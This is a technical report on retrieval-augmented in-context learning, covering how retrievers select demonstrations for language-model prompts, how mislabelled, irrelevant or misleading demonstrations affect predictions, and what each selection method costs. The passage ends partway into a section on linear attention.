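# Retrieval-augmented in-context learning: how the quality and contamination of retrieved demonstrations affect predictions

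## What retrieved demonstrations are and how they enter a prediction

Retrieval-augmented in-context learning is a way of getting answers from a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. For each new question, software searches a collection of solved examples, called demonstrations, and places the few that most resemble the question ahead of it in the model's input (the prompt). The model then continues the text, and its continuation is the answer. The model is not retrained, so the examples can affect the answer only through the prompt. The answer therefore depends partly on what the collection contains and who has been able to add to it.

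The method builds on in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made this ability widely known through GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In that paper, a zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the question but no examples, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3. On WebQuestions, a test of factual questions, GPT-3 got 14.4% right with a zero-shot prompt, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% with a few-shot prompt. The examples were other questions with their own answers, so the facts in them are unlikely to explain the gain. Brown and colleagues guessed that the model was unfamiliar with the test's questions or the expected style of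 answer. They took no position on whether a model learns a task from its examples or only recognises one it saw in training.

They also drew their examples at random. Within a year, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, instead searched for examples similar to each question. Machine translation had used a similar approach earlier. According to *Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation* (2025), some of the oldest data-driven translation systems began by finding the most relevant entries in a memory of past translations. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 22 papers on the technique in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* and complained that each used its own terminology.

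### A film review, step by step

Suppose a website wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A new review arrives:

> Slow to start, but by the end I did not want it to finish.

The query is the new input whose answer the system has to predict, here a review that most readers would call positive. The website has a pool (or retrieval corpus) of *m* = 10,000 older reviews that its staff have labelled. Each stored review with its label is a demonstration, an input paired with an answer that can serve as an example. The prompt has room for *n* = 3 demonstrations.

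A procedure called the retriever does the choosing. In the common version it turns each review into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate neural network computes from the text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that lie close together. It then scores every stored review by its similarity to the query, meaning the closeness of the two inputs, and returns the top three. (Some retrievers count shared words instead.) Say it returns these:

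| | Retrieved review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | "A slow first hour, then an ending I will remember for years." | positive |
| B | "Slow at the start and slower by the end." | negative |
| C | "I did not expect to like it, and I stayed for the credits." | positive |

The software writes an instruction, then the three reviews with their labels, then the query with its label left blank. The model assigns a probability to each word that could fill the blank, and the software takes whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher one. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, put the whole procedure into two formulas. With this report's letters swapped in they come to

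$$C_q = \operatorname{top}_n \, s(x_q, x_i), \qquad \hat{y}_q = \arg\max_y P(y \mid C_q, x_q)$$

where $x_q$ is the query, $(x_i, y_i)$ is a demonstration in the pool, $s$ is the similarity score, $C_q$ is the set of *n* demonstrations with the highest scores, and $\hat{y}_q$ is the predicted answer.

The score $s$ uses $x_i$ but not $y_i$. If an employee had mislabelled review A as negative, it would rank just as high and enter the prompt with the wrong label. It would then influence the answer through attention, which computes each position in a text as a weighted mix of information from earlier positions. The weights vary with the query, so A may influence the answer more than C. Nothing in the prompt marks one label as more reliable than another.

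A prediction depends on both the demonstrations and the model's prior, which is what it would answer from its training alone. An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how much the prior can contribute. They asked GPT-3 to classify film reviews from IMDB, using three labelled sentences retrieved from a different film-review dataset, SST-2, as demonstrations. When a general-purpose embedding network chose the sentences, a majority vote among their labels was right 50.20% of the time, which is about chance, while GPT-3 was right 91.99% of the time with the same sentences. GPT-3 cannot have been copying the retrieved labels, and presumably the examples mostly showed it which task to do and in what format. When Liu and colleagues first trained the embedding network on film sentiment, the vote reached 92.46% and GPT-3 reached 93.43%.

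### One set for every query, or a new set each time

A fixed set of examples is used for every query, so it suits some queries better than others. Three reviews that complain about pacing help somewhat with the query above but very little with a sarcastic review of a musical. Luo and colleagues argue more generally that a single set is likely to fall short when the queries vary a lot.

The choice of examples matters. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 five different random sets on SST-2, its accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. On 100 factual questions, it answered 46% correctly when given the ten stored questions closest to each query and 31% when given the ten farthest. In the IMDB test, accuracy averaged 87.95% with random examples, about four points lower than with retrieved ones. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) found the same sensitivity in two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3-8B,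 when they extracted fields from scanned forms. The models always received three demonstrations, and changing which three measurably changed the results.

Most of that evidence, though, compares retrieved examples with random or distant ones. The advantage shrinks against a good fixed set. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on six tests of reasoning and fact-checking. Five examples retrieved from a pool of 300 gave the best average accuracy, 78.33%, compared with 77.83% for a fixed set of 200 examples and 74.50% for no examples. On tests with a single best configuration, its lead over the runner-up was never statistically significant. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) had a small model extract safety concepts from 300 accident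 reports, with four examples per prompt. Retrieved examples scored 0.75 points higher than fixed ones, with a confidence interval from −0.92 to 2.40, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) condensed a large set of examples into one page of notes per task. The notes did about as well as eight retrieved demonstrations, at a similar prompt length.

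Retrieval therefore looks like a dependable improvement on randomly chosen examples. Its advantage over a long or carefully prepared fixed set is small, and much of the benefit may be that it needs fewer examples. In the GPT-4o-mini tests, five retrieved examples worked as well as 200 fixed ones. The accuracy figures here come from GPT-3, GPT-4o-mini and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. None of these is close to the strongest models of late 2026, which may gain more or less from retrieved examples.

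### Demonstrations and passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a better-known technique with a similar name, but it retrieves passages rather than demonstrations. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and trained a system to fetch the chunks relevant to a question. A demonstration is a solved example of the task, whereas a passage is plain text that supplies facts but has no answer attached. For the film review, a retrieved passage might be a plot summary or an article about the director, neither of which would show whether a review like this one counts as positive.

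Papers use the names of the two techniques inconsistently. Krazius and colleagues call their method RAG, but explain that it retrieves examples and no outside knowledge. The "RAG baseline" in *UniMem* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, retrieves the three most similar training examples with their answers. Some systems put both examples and outside knowledge into one prompt. In *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026), Monajatipoor, Mohaghegh and colleagues work with demonstrations that themselves contain long retrieved passages, and they warn that either the demonstrations or the passages can obscure the evidence with distracting text.

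Retrieved demonstrations can improve predictions more than other retrieved material does. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) tested a code-writing model on programming interfaces it had not seen before. With nothing retrieved, 0.7% of its programs passed. The pass rate rose to 25.6% with retrieved surface information about the interface, 26.1% with the interface's source code, and 44.8% with examples of its use.

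Demonstrations and passages also fail differently. *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025) corrupted demonstrations by flipping some of their labels or by showing the same input twice with conflicting labels. Passages have no labels to flip, and it corrupted them by adding unrelated paragraphs. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model instructed to answer only from the context received three true but off-topic passages and declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no context and a slightly different instruction, it was right 83.7% of the time. An off-topic demonstration gives a model no such reason to abstain, because demonstrations aren't expected to contain the answer to the query. Findings about misleading passages may therefore show how a model weighs its prompt against its prior, which is relevant to demonstrations too, but they don't show the effect of wrong labels.

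### Ways a demonstration can be bad

The table below uses the film review to show four faults. Each row shows what might end up in the prompt instead of good examples.

| Fault | Review in the prompt | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "The cinema has two screens and a car park." | positive |
| Mislabelled | "Slow at the start and slower by the end." | positive |
| Consistent with a false rule | Reviews A, B and C together | negative, positive, negative |
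| Correct but misleading | "By the end I did not want to hear another word." | negative |

An irrelevant demonstration has an input with no bearing on the task. It takes up room and may blur what the task is.

A mislabelled demonstration pairs a relevant input with the wrong answer. Wrong answers that follow no consistent pattern are label noise, and the correct demonstrations around them contradict them.

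Demonstrations that follow a false rule also have wrong answers, but those answers are consistent with one another. In the third row every label is reversed, so a model that correctly infers this rule from its examples and applies it will wrongly label the new review negative.

The problem in the last row is the least obvious because the label is correct, since the reviewer plainly hated the film. But the review shares the words "by the end I did not want" with the query, whose verdict is the opposite, so a model that relies on the shared wording will predict the wrong label. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled negative, as an example that could mislead a model about a plainly worded positive sentence. Correct demonstrations can also fit more than one rule. If the retriever had returned three negative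 reviews that all mention slowness, their labels would fit the rule "slow means negative" as well as they fit the intended task. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) found that accuracy was lower with examples that fit several rules than with examples that fit only one.

Qiu and colleagues separate two properties that are easy to run together. Correctness belongs to a single demonstration: its answer is the one the task assigns to its input. Utility is how much including the demonstration raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer, and it depends on the query and on the rest of the prompt. They define it as

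$$\text{utility of demonstration } i = R(D \text{ without } i) - R(D)$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations in the prompt and $R$ is the error rate over the queries of interest. A positive value means the demonstration helps, and a correct demonstration can have a negative one. Song and colleagues use a cruder measure for a single query: 1 if the model answers correctly with that demonstration alone in the prompt, 0 if it does not. Theirs is cheaper to compute, but it misses what demonstrations do in combination, and it gives credit to a useless example whenever the model would have been right anyway.

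A pool is contaminated when it contains demonstrations that are wrong, misleading, planted, or copies of the test items. (Brown and colleagues used "data contamination" more narrowly, for test questions that had ended up in a model's training text.) Copies count as contamination because they distort measurement. If the new review is already in the pool with its label, a right answer shows only that the search found it.

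### When the pool and the query disagree

Calling a demonstration mislabelled assumes that the review has one right label, which is not always true. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, worked with a sentiment dataset in which several people rated each sentence and about 40% of the labels disagreed. They treated each rater as a separate target to predict, so one rater's label may be honest and still be wrong for another. They call this kind of difference between pool and query posterior drift, meaning that the same input has a different right answer. In covariate shift, the right answers stay the same but the mix of inputs differs. For example, a pool of mostly horror reviews has covariate shift if the website now gets mostly comedy reviews, and a pool labelled by critics who count any slowness as a fault has posterior drift if the website's readers do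 not mind it.

Some reviews are so mixed that even the best possible predictor will sometimes get them wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure excess risk, a predictor's error rate minus the lowest error rate any predictor could reach. If the best possible predictor errs on 8% of reviews and the website's system errs on 13%, the excess risk is 5 percentage points.

Statisticians divide such avoidable error into variance, which comes from the particular examples the predictor happened to receive, and bias, the systematic error that remains after this random variation averages out. One careless label among three demonstrations can change an answer, but a larger *n* reduces its influence. If the critics who dislike slowness labelled the whole pool, increasing *n* from 3 to 300 would leave the demonstrations with the same bias.

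## How a retriever chooses demonstrations

The retrieval formula above does not specify the score $s$. The simplest scores measure how similar a stored input is to the query. Later ones estimate whether an example will help the model answer, and some score a group of examples together. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2021 and 2023 on models much weaker than today's, so the exact sizes of the early gains are mostly of historical interest. Two studies from November 2026 tested more directly how much an example's similarity to the query differs from its usefulness to the model.

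### Shared words and nearby embeddings

BM25 is an older search-engine formula that counts the words a stored input shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, write its core as

$$s(x_q, x_i) = \sum_{t \in x_q} \operatorname{idf}(t)\,\operatorname{tf}(t, x_i)$$

where $t$ runs over the words of the query, $\operatorname{tf}$ grows with the number of times $t$ appears in the stored input, and $\operatorname{idf}$ is larger for words that few stored inputs contain. In the film example, "the" counts for almost nothing and "slow" for rather more. Review B ("Slow at the start and slower by the end") shares "slow", "start" and "end" with the query, while review A shares little besides "slow". BM25 would therefore probably rank B above A, although B has the opposite label to the query.

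Embedding similarity usually means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$s(x_q, x_i) = \frac{v_q \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_q \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $v_q$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of the query and the stored input. The score is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike BM25, this score can match "an ending I will remember for years" with "I did not want it to finish". Its weakness is that each text must fit into a single vector, and what that vector preserves depends on how the network was trained.

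Liu and colleagues first fully tested this method on GPT-3 in January 2021. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 28.6% with random examples to 41.6% with retrieved ones. When GPT-3 had to describe a table in a sentence, retrieved examples raised BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human-written reference, from 28.4 to 40.3. The results also depended on the embedding network. On TriviaQA, examples retrieved by a network trained only on general text led to lower accuracy than random ones (57.5% against 59.2%). Training the network further on judging pairs of sentences raised accuracy to 62.4%, but slightly lowered the scores on film reviews and tables.

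Part of the gain on Natural Questions probably comes from the retriever finding the same question with its answer attached, rather than from the model learning from examples. Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, noticed that some of the dataset's test questions are paraphrases of training questions. In the GPT-3 experiment, copying the answer of the nearest stored question was right 24.0% of the time.

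Neither BM25 nor embedding similarity is clearly better for choosing demonstrations. Wang and colleagues tested both on 30 tasks, using LLaMA-7B as the answering model and eight examples in each few-shot prompt. The average score was 44.9 with no examples, 57.9 with random examples, 61.3 with BM25, and 61.4 and 62.1 with two embedding networks. Most of the gain over a zero-shot prompt came from having examples, and choosing similar ones added a few points.

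### Training the retriever on a model's feedback

A retriever can also learn which examples help. *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, December 2021) introduced EPR (Efficient Prompt Retrieval), a method for semantic parsing. Semantic parsing turns a request such as "call Zoey's wife" into a structured command that software can run.

EPR starts from a training question $x$ whose right answer $y$ is known. BM25 fetches 50 other training examples whose answers resemble $y$. A scoring model, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion weights, then takes each candidate alone, followed by $x$, and assigns a probability to the right answer:

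$$u_i = P(y \mid (x_i, y_i), x)$$

The five candidates with the highest $u_i$ become positive examples and the five with the lowest become negative ones. Two networks, $f$ for queries and $g$ for demonstrations, then learn embeddings that separate the positives from the negatives. The retriever's score is $s = f(x_q) \cdot g(x_i, y_i)$, and training minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_j e^{s_j^-}}$$

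where $s^+$ is the score of a positive example and the $s_j^-$ are the scores of negative ones. With one of each, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the positive is ahead by 2. Once training is over, the system needs only to embed each new query and search. Unlike BM25 or plain embedding similarity, this score depends on the demonstration's label, because $g$ takes the input and answer together.

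On BREAK, a test of breaking questions into steps, GPT-Neo also answered the queries, and got 31.9% right with demonstrations chosen by EPR and 26.0% with those chosen by BM25. On two sets of spoken-style commands, the scores were 64.2% with EPR and 52.9% with BM25 for MTOP, and 54.3% and 46.1% for SMCalFlow. Much of the benefit came from demonstrations that the model could use as templates. On MTOP, 84.5% of the outputs had the same structure as one of the demonstrations, once names and other details were masked. Those outputs were right 71.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the rest.

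EPR needs a new retriever for every task. Li, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Demonstration Retriever for In-Context Learning*, trained a single one, UDR, for about 40 tasks by adding a short task instruction to each text before embedding it. They also used more of the feedback. EPR records only whether a candidate landed near the top or the bottom of the list, whereas UDR learns from its rank. The penalty for putting candidate $j$ above candidate $i$ has the weight

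$$w = \max\left(0, \frac{1}{r_i} - \frac{1}{r_j}\right)$$

where $r$ is the candidate's rank by the scoring model's probability. Confusing ranks 1 and 10 has a weight of 0.9, and confusing ranks 9 and 10 a weight of about 0.01. Li and colleagues alternated between training and searching, so that each improved retriever proposed candidates for the next round.

LLM-R, Wang and colleagues' method from July 2023, adds another model between the scoring of candidates and the retriever. Each candidate again gets a score for how probable it makes the right answer, but the scale of those scores varies a lot from question to question. A second network therefore learns to reproduce the ranking while seeing the right answer, and the retriever learns to imitate that network without seeing it. The extra step improved results by only 0.8 points. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, and each row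 has its own mix of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and test | Answering model | Random | BM25 | EPR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR, 19 classification and multiple-choice tasks | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 47.3 | 57.7 | 68.8 | 73.2 |
| UDR, 18 text-generation tasks | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 15.8 | 24.2 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| LLM-R, 30 mixed tasks | LLaMA-7B | 57.9 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 66.5 |

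Training a retriever helped on average, but it achieved little on some tasks. LLM-R's gains were small on most tasks that depend on common sense or remembered facts, presumably because the examples don't supply the knowledge the model lacks. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, it did worse than random selection. Many SQuAD questions refer to the same passage, so the retriever often returned nearly identical examples.

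### Choosing a set

The methods so far score each demonstration separately, although the model receives several at once. Suppose the website's pool also holds the four positive reviews below. The invented numbers show how well each review covers three parts of the query "Slow to start, but by the end I did not want it to finish."

| | Stored review | "Slow to start" | "by the end" | "did not want it to finish" | Sum |
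|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | "Slow to start, but good by the end." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| E | "Slow to start, but great by the end." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| F | "Rather slow to start, but good by the end." | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| G | "I did not want to leave my seat." | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A retriever that scores each review separately returns D, E and F, which are all examples of a good ending outweighing a slow start. But the difficult part of the query is a phrase that uses "not" to express praise, and only G has such a phrase.

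Gupta and colleagues proposed in May 2023 to score the set as a whole:

$$\text{coverage}(x_q, C) = \sum_{a} \max_{i \in C} c(a, i)$$

Here $a$ runs over the aspects of the query, $C$ is the set of demonstrations, and $c(a, i)$ is how well demonstration $i$ covers aspect $a$. Because only the best match for each aspect counts, a second copy adds nothing. D, E and F score 2.1, while D, E and G score 2.8. Trying every set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one demonstration at a time. It picks D, then G, which adds 0.7. No remaining review can add anything, so it starts a fresh round and picks E. In the paper's preferred version, the aspects are the query's individual words, each with an embedding that reflects its context, and $c$ is the similarity between a query word and its closest match among the demonstration's words.

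The paper's example is a calendar request, "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". Selecting by similarity retrieved two requests for a meeting with Jim, neither of which showed how to look up a manager, and the model's command was wrong. Selecting for coverage kept one of them and added a less similar request about Doug and his boss, which contained the missing step. Across 15 datasets and seven models, choosing examples as a set beat choosing them individually by up to 17 points on average on tasks that combine parts of several examples. The method needs no training, and on those tasks it also outperformed trained retrievers, including EPR.

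In February 2023 Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, had already combined set selection with training. Their method, CEIL, uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members differ. It ranks a set $C$ by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i \in C} r_i + \log \det(L_C)$$

where $r_i$ is the similarity of demonstration $i$ to the query, $L_C$ is a table of the similarities among the demonstrations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The determinant, $\det$, shrinks as the members grow alike. For two demonstrations with embeddings of length 1 and similarity 0.5 it is $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. At a similarity of 0.99 it is about 0.02, and for exact copies it is zero, which rules the set out. CEIL learns its embeddings by comparing whole sets of 16 examples according to the probability that each set gives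 the right answer.

CEIL averaged 56.76 on 12 datasets with GPT-Neo answering, compared with 53.37 for EPR and 45.84 for BM25. Diversity did little by itself, as the average was 45.43 when Ye and colleagues applied the same set formula to an untrained embedding network, about the same as 45.65 for plain similarity. The best balance between similarity and diversity varied by task, with more diversity working best for semantic parsing and more similarity for sentiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, random examples scored 42.51, higher than BM25 (36.12), EPR (36.77) and CEIL (37.18).

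### How similarity and utility come apart

Results from Rubin and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that the pool often contains a good demonstration when the retriever chooses something else. With a single demonstration chosen by EPR, the model answered 23.0% of BREAK queries correctly, but for 53.6% of the queries, at least one of 50 candidates would have produced the right answer. The second figure is a ceiling, because the right answer was used both to find the 50 candidates and to identify the one that worked.

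The November 2026 study by Song and colleagues tries to close some of that gap without training a retriever. It uses decision models, which return a probability for each option in a decision instead of writing text, and which follow the design of Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI. Embedding similarity first finds the 20 nearest demonstrations. For each one the decision model receives the task, the query and the candidate with its label, and has to judge whether the candidate would help classify the query. The score is the probability of "yes":

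$$s(x_q, x_i, y_i) = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{task}, x_q, x_i, y_i)$$

The *n* candidates with the highest scores go into the prompt. Song and colleagues tested two open decision models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on five classification datasets. With eight demonstrations, reranking raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B by 3.3 points with either decision model. It raised that of Qwen3-1.7B by 4.5 or 6.3 points, depending on the decision model. Two models with 8 billion weights gained between 1.2 and 3.5 points. The smaller decision model usually did as well as the larger one or better.

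Reranking did not always help. With a single demonstration it lowered the average for Llama-3.2-1B, from 60.63% to 59.46% or 57.73%. To see whether the swaps themselves were improvements, Song and colleagues compared the examples that reranking brought in with those it pushed out:

$$\text{gain} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in \text{added}} u_i - \operatorname{mean}_{i \in \text{dropped}} u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is their single-example measure of utility, which is either 1 or 0. For Llama-3.2-1B the gain was positive on three datasets but negative on SST-2 and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On SST-2, accuracy with eight examples fell from 65.48% to about 61%, as the negative gain suggested. The same model scored 89.68% with no demonstrations, so the retrieved examples were already hurting accuracy there. On MNLI, however, accuracy rose from 46.35% to 49.95% or 52.45%.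 The MNLI examples that looked less useful one at a time worked better together, which is a reason to distrust single-example scores, including the $u_i$ that EPR learns from.

A second study from the same month, *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested similarity-based retrieval on a robot. The robot's policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and its weights stayed fixed. The full pool holds 20 recorded demonstrations per task, and at every step software adds to the context the four recorded frames that look most like the current camera view. The researchers varied which five of the 20 demonstrations the pool contained.

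To measure utility they drew 60 random sets of five for each task and ran the simulated robot ten times with each set. They then fitted the success rate $V$ of a set $C$ as a sum of contributions from its members:

$$V(C) \approx b + \sum_{i \in C} \varphi_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\varphi_i$ is the estimated utility of demonstration $i$. On new starting positions, over 19 tasks and 760 trials per method, the five demonstrations with the highest $\varphi$ succeeded 66.4% of the time. The five most similar to the opening scene succeeded 55.7% of the time, and five random ones 55.5%. Choosing by utility was therefore about 11 points better than choosing by similarity, which itself did no better than chance. The five demonstrations with the lowest $\varphi$ managed 43.8%. In the task of putting a wine bottle on a rack, the demonstration that similarity ranked first was 19th of 20 by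 measured utility.

The study covers one version of one policy, and three other versions were unusable because they failed a check of whether they depended on their demonstrations. Li and colleagues also kept only tasks of middling difficulty, so their gain is weak evidence about tasks the policy nearly always completes or fails. Utility scores for individual demonstrations were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.14 between rankings from two halves of the data, but the ranking was clearly informative in aggregate. The advantage over choosing by similarity shrank to only 0.7 points when the pool held ten demonstrations instead of five.

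Similarity did work for recognising the task. When Li and colleagues mixed the demonstrations of two tasks with different-looking scenes, the five nearest demonstrations always came from the right task. When the two tasks shared a scene and differed only in their goal, about half did. This may explain why similarity looks better in the language experiments. In a pool of varied requests, similarity can find an example with the right structure, and on BREAK, choosing examples with BM25 instead of at random raised accuracy from 1.7% to 26.0%. The 20 robot demonstrations all showed the same task, so choosing among them by similarity could add little.

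### What each method costs

All these methods need a pool of solved examples. They differ in how much work they require before the first query and for each query, and in what happens when the answering model changes.

| Method | Work before the first query | Added work per query | New answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Index the pool's words | Word search | No change |
| Embedding similarity | Embed each stored input | Embed the query | No change |
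| Coverage selection | Embed every word in the pool | Embed and compare the query's words | No change |
| EPR | About 2.2 million scoring calls for 44,000 training questions, then training | Embed the query | Can keep the retriever |
| UDR | About 8 days on eight A100 graphics processors, for some 40 tasks | Embed the query | Can keep the retriever |
| LLM-R | Scoring calls for up to 30,000 questions per dataset, then training two networks, usually twice | Embed the query | Can keep the retriever |
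| CEIL | Up to 2.2 million scoring calls with 16 examples each, starting from a trained EPR | Embed the query and search for a set | Can keep the retriever |
| Decision-model reranking | As for embedding similarity | 20 decision calls | No change |
| Measured utility (robot) | 600 trial runs per task, about 8.4 GPU-hours | None | Needs new trials |

The two most demanding kinds of utility estimate can be approximated with fewer model calls or trial runs. Song and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the decision model. Training took up to 64,000 decision calls per dataset, but the network then replaced those 20 calls per query. With four demonstrations, it beat similarity by an average of 3.0 points on Llama-3.2-1B and 3.7 on Qwen3-1.7B. On datasets left out of its training, it still gained 1.6 and 2.0 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper gives two different similarity baselines,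 78.47% and 74.80%, so the 0.4-point gain is hard to interpret. On two stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, the network added 1.0 and 0.6 points, a handful of queries in each dataset's 500-query test. In the robot study, trying ten random sets ten times each and keeping the best gave two-thirds of the gain with 100 trial runs instead of 600.

A retriever trained on one model's feedback can also choose useful examples for another model. Rubin and colleagues trained retrievers on GPT-Neo's feedback and used them to choose examples for much larger models. On MTOP, GPT-3 scored 62.6% with these examples, compared with 52.5% with examples chosen by BM25. On BREAK, Codex, a large code-writing model, did no better when it scored examples for itself (29.3%) than when it used GPT-Neo's choices (29.5%).

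LLM-R's advantage over BM25 shrank as the model got stronger, from 7.4 points on GPT-Neo to 4.2 on LLaMA-13B and 0.4 on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The EPR result on GPT-3 goes the other way, plausibly because MTOP's commands follow a format that no model would produce without examples. By contrast, a strong model can do many of LLM-R's 30 tasks, such as judging sentiment, with whatever examples it gets.

Training the retriever creates another problem when the pool contains errors. With BM25 or plain similarity, a mislabelled review can do harm only if it reaches the prompt. EPR, UDR, LLM-R and CEIL also treat stored answers as correct during training. If the website had mislabelled review A as negative and used it as a training question, the retriever would learn to favour examples that push the model towards "negative" for a review that praises the film. A decision model receives each candidate's label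 along with its text, so it could in principle mark down a review whose label is plainly wrong.

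## Distance to the query and the number of examples

A retriever ranks the pool by similarity to the query, but someone still has to decide how many demonstrations to show. The second-nearest demonstration resembles the query slightly less than the nearest, and the fiftieth may barely resemble it. Each added demonstration therefore gives the model more evidence, but of lower quality than the one before.

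One way to study this trade-off is to treat the model as if it averaged the answers of its demonstrations and gave closer ones more weight. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proposed that language models do something like this:

$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x_q, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x_q, x_i)}$$

Statisticians call this kernel regression. The kernel $K$ is a score that is higher for inputs closer to the query, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. When the answers are labels such as "positive", the formula amounts to a weighted vote.

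### Averaging the neighbours' answers

Suppose the film website predicts a star rating instead of a label. The stored reviews nearest to the query lie on one side of it, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. The true rating rises by one star per unit of distance, and each stored rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars. The system takes a plain average of the *n* nearest ratings.

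Two things go wrong. The average distance of the neighbours is 0.05(*n* + 1), so their ratings are too high by that amount on average, which is the bias. The random errors cancel only partly, which leaves a variance of 0.25/*n*. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

$$0.0025(n+1)^2 + \frac{0.25}{n}$$

| *n* | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
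| 2 | 0.023 | 0.125 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.140 |
| 10 | 0.303 | 0.025 | 0.328 |

Three neighbours are best here, and ten are worse than one. But the best number depends on the noise and on how densely the pool covers the area around the query. If the random errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, a single neighbour would be best. If the pool were ten times denser, with neighbours at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, the best number would be 17 and the error would fall to 0.023. The neighbours here are all on one side of the query, much as they would be at the edge of the pool's coverage. Neighbours on both sides would cancel much of the bias. If the pool's answers followed a different rule, that would add a bias even at distance zero.

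The weights matter as much as the cut-off. If the system uses all ten neighbours but gives each one 61% of the weight of the one before, the error is 0.123, the same as for the best plain average. A model that weights its demonstrations well therefore loses little accuracy when the list is too long, whereas a model that weights them equally depends on the retriever to keep the list short enough.

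Han and colleagues offer a proof and an experiment. The proof assumes the model's training text came from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a word at each step. Under that assumption, as *n* grows, the ideal prediction from the demonstrations gets closer to the kernel formula, to within a gap that is larger for tasks that differ more from the training text.

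The experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the film-review sentences of SST-2. It averaged the demonstrations' labels, weighting each label by the attention that an individual attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention in each layer) gave to its demonstration. In the best heads, the result matched GPT-J's own prediction up to 89.2% of the time and the correct label 86.4% of the time. GPT-J itself was right 89.6% of the time. Two predictors with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 79% of sentences, so the match probably reflects more than both being usually right. However, picking the best heads from several hundred inflates the agreement figure.

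The kernel view also explains why similar examples help. Han and colleagues compare retrieval to choosing a narrower kernel, which reduces bias by excluding distant points. The model's own kernel may differ from the retriever's similarity score, so they suggest using retrievers that measure similarity much as the model does.

They also list two things the kernel regression view cannot explain. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but a language model's answer does. Models also often predict well with random labels, which should make an average useless. The IMDB test also suggests that the view is incomplete, since GPT-3 was right about 92% of the time with three retrieved examples whose majority label was correct only at chance. If the labels had been independent coin flips, all three would have been wrong for one query in eight, and no weighting could have been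 right more than 87.5% of the time. The model's prior must have contributed, and kernel regression has no term for it.

### A model simple enough to solve exactly

Theorists who want exact error formulas usually study a much smaller predictor than a language model. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, and its answer is $y = x^\top\beta$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The list $\beta$ is the rule that the examples in one prompt share, and the predictor has to work it out from them. One layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the attention in language models, predicts

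$$\hat{y}_q = x_q^\top W \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\, y_i$$

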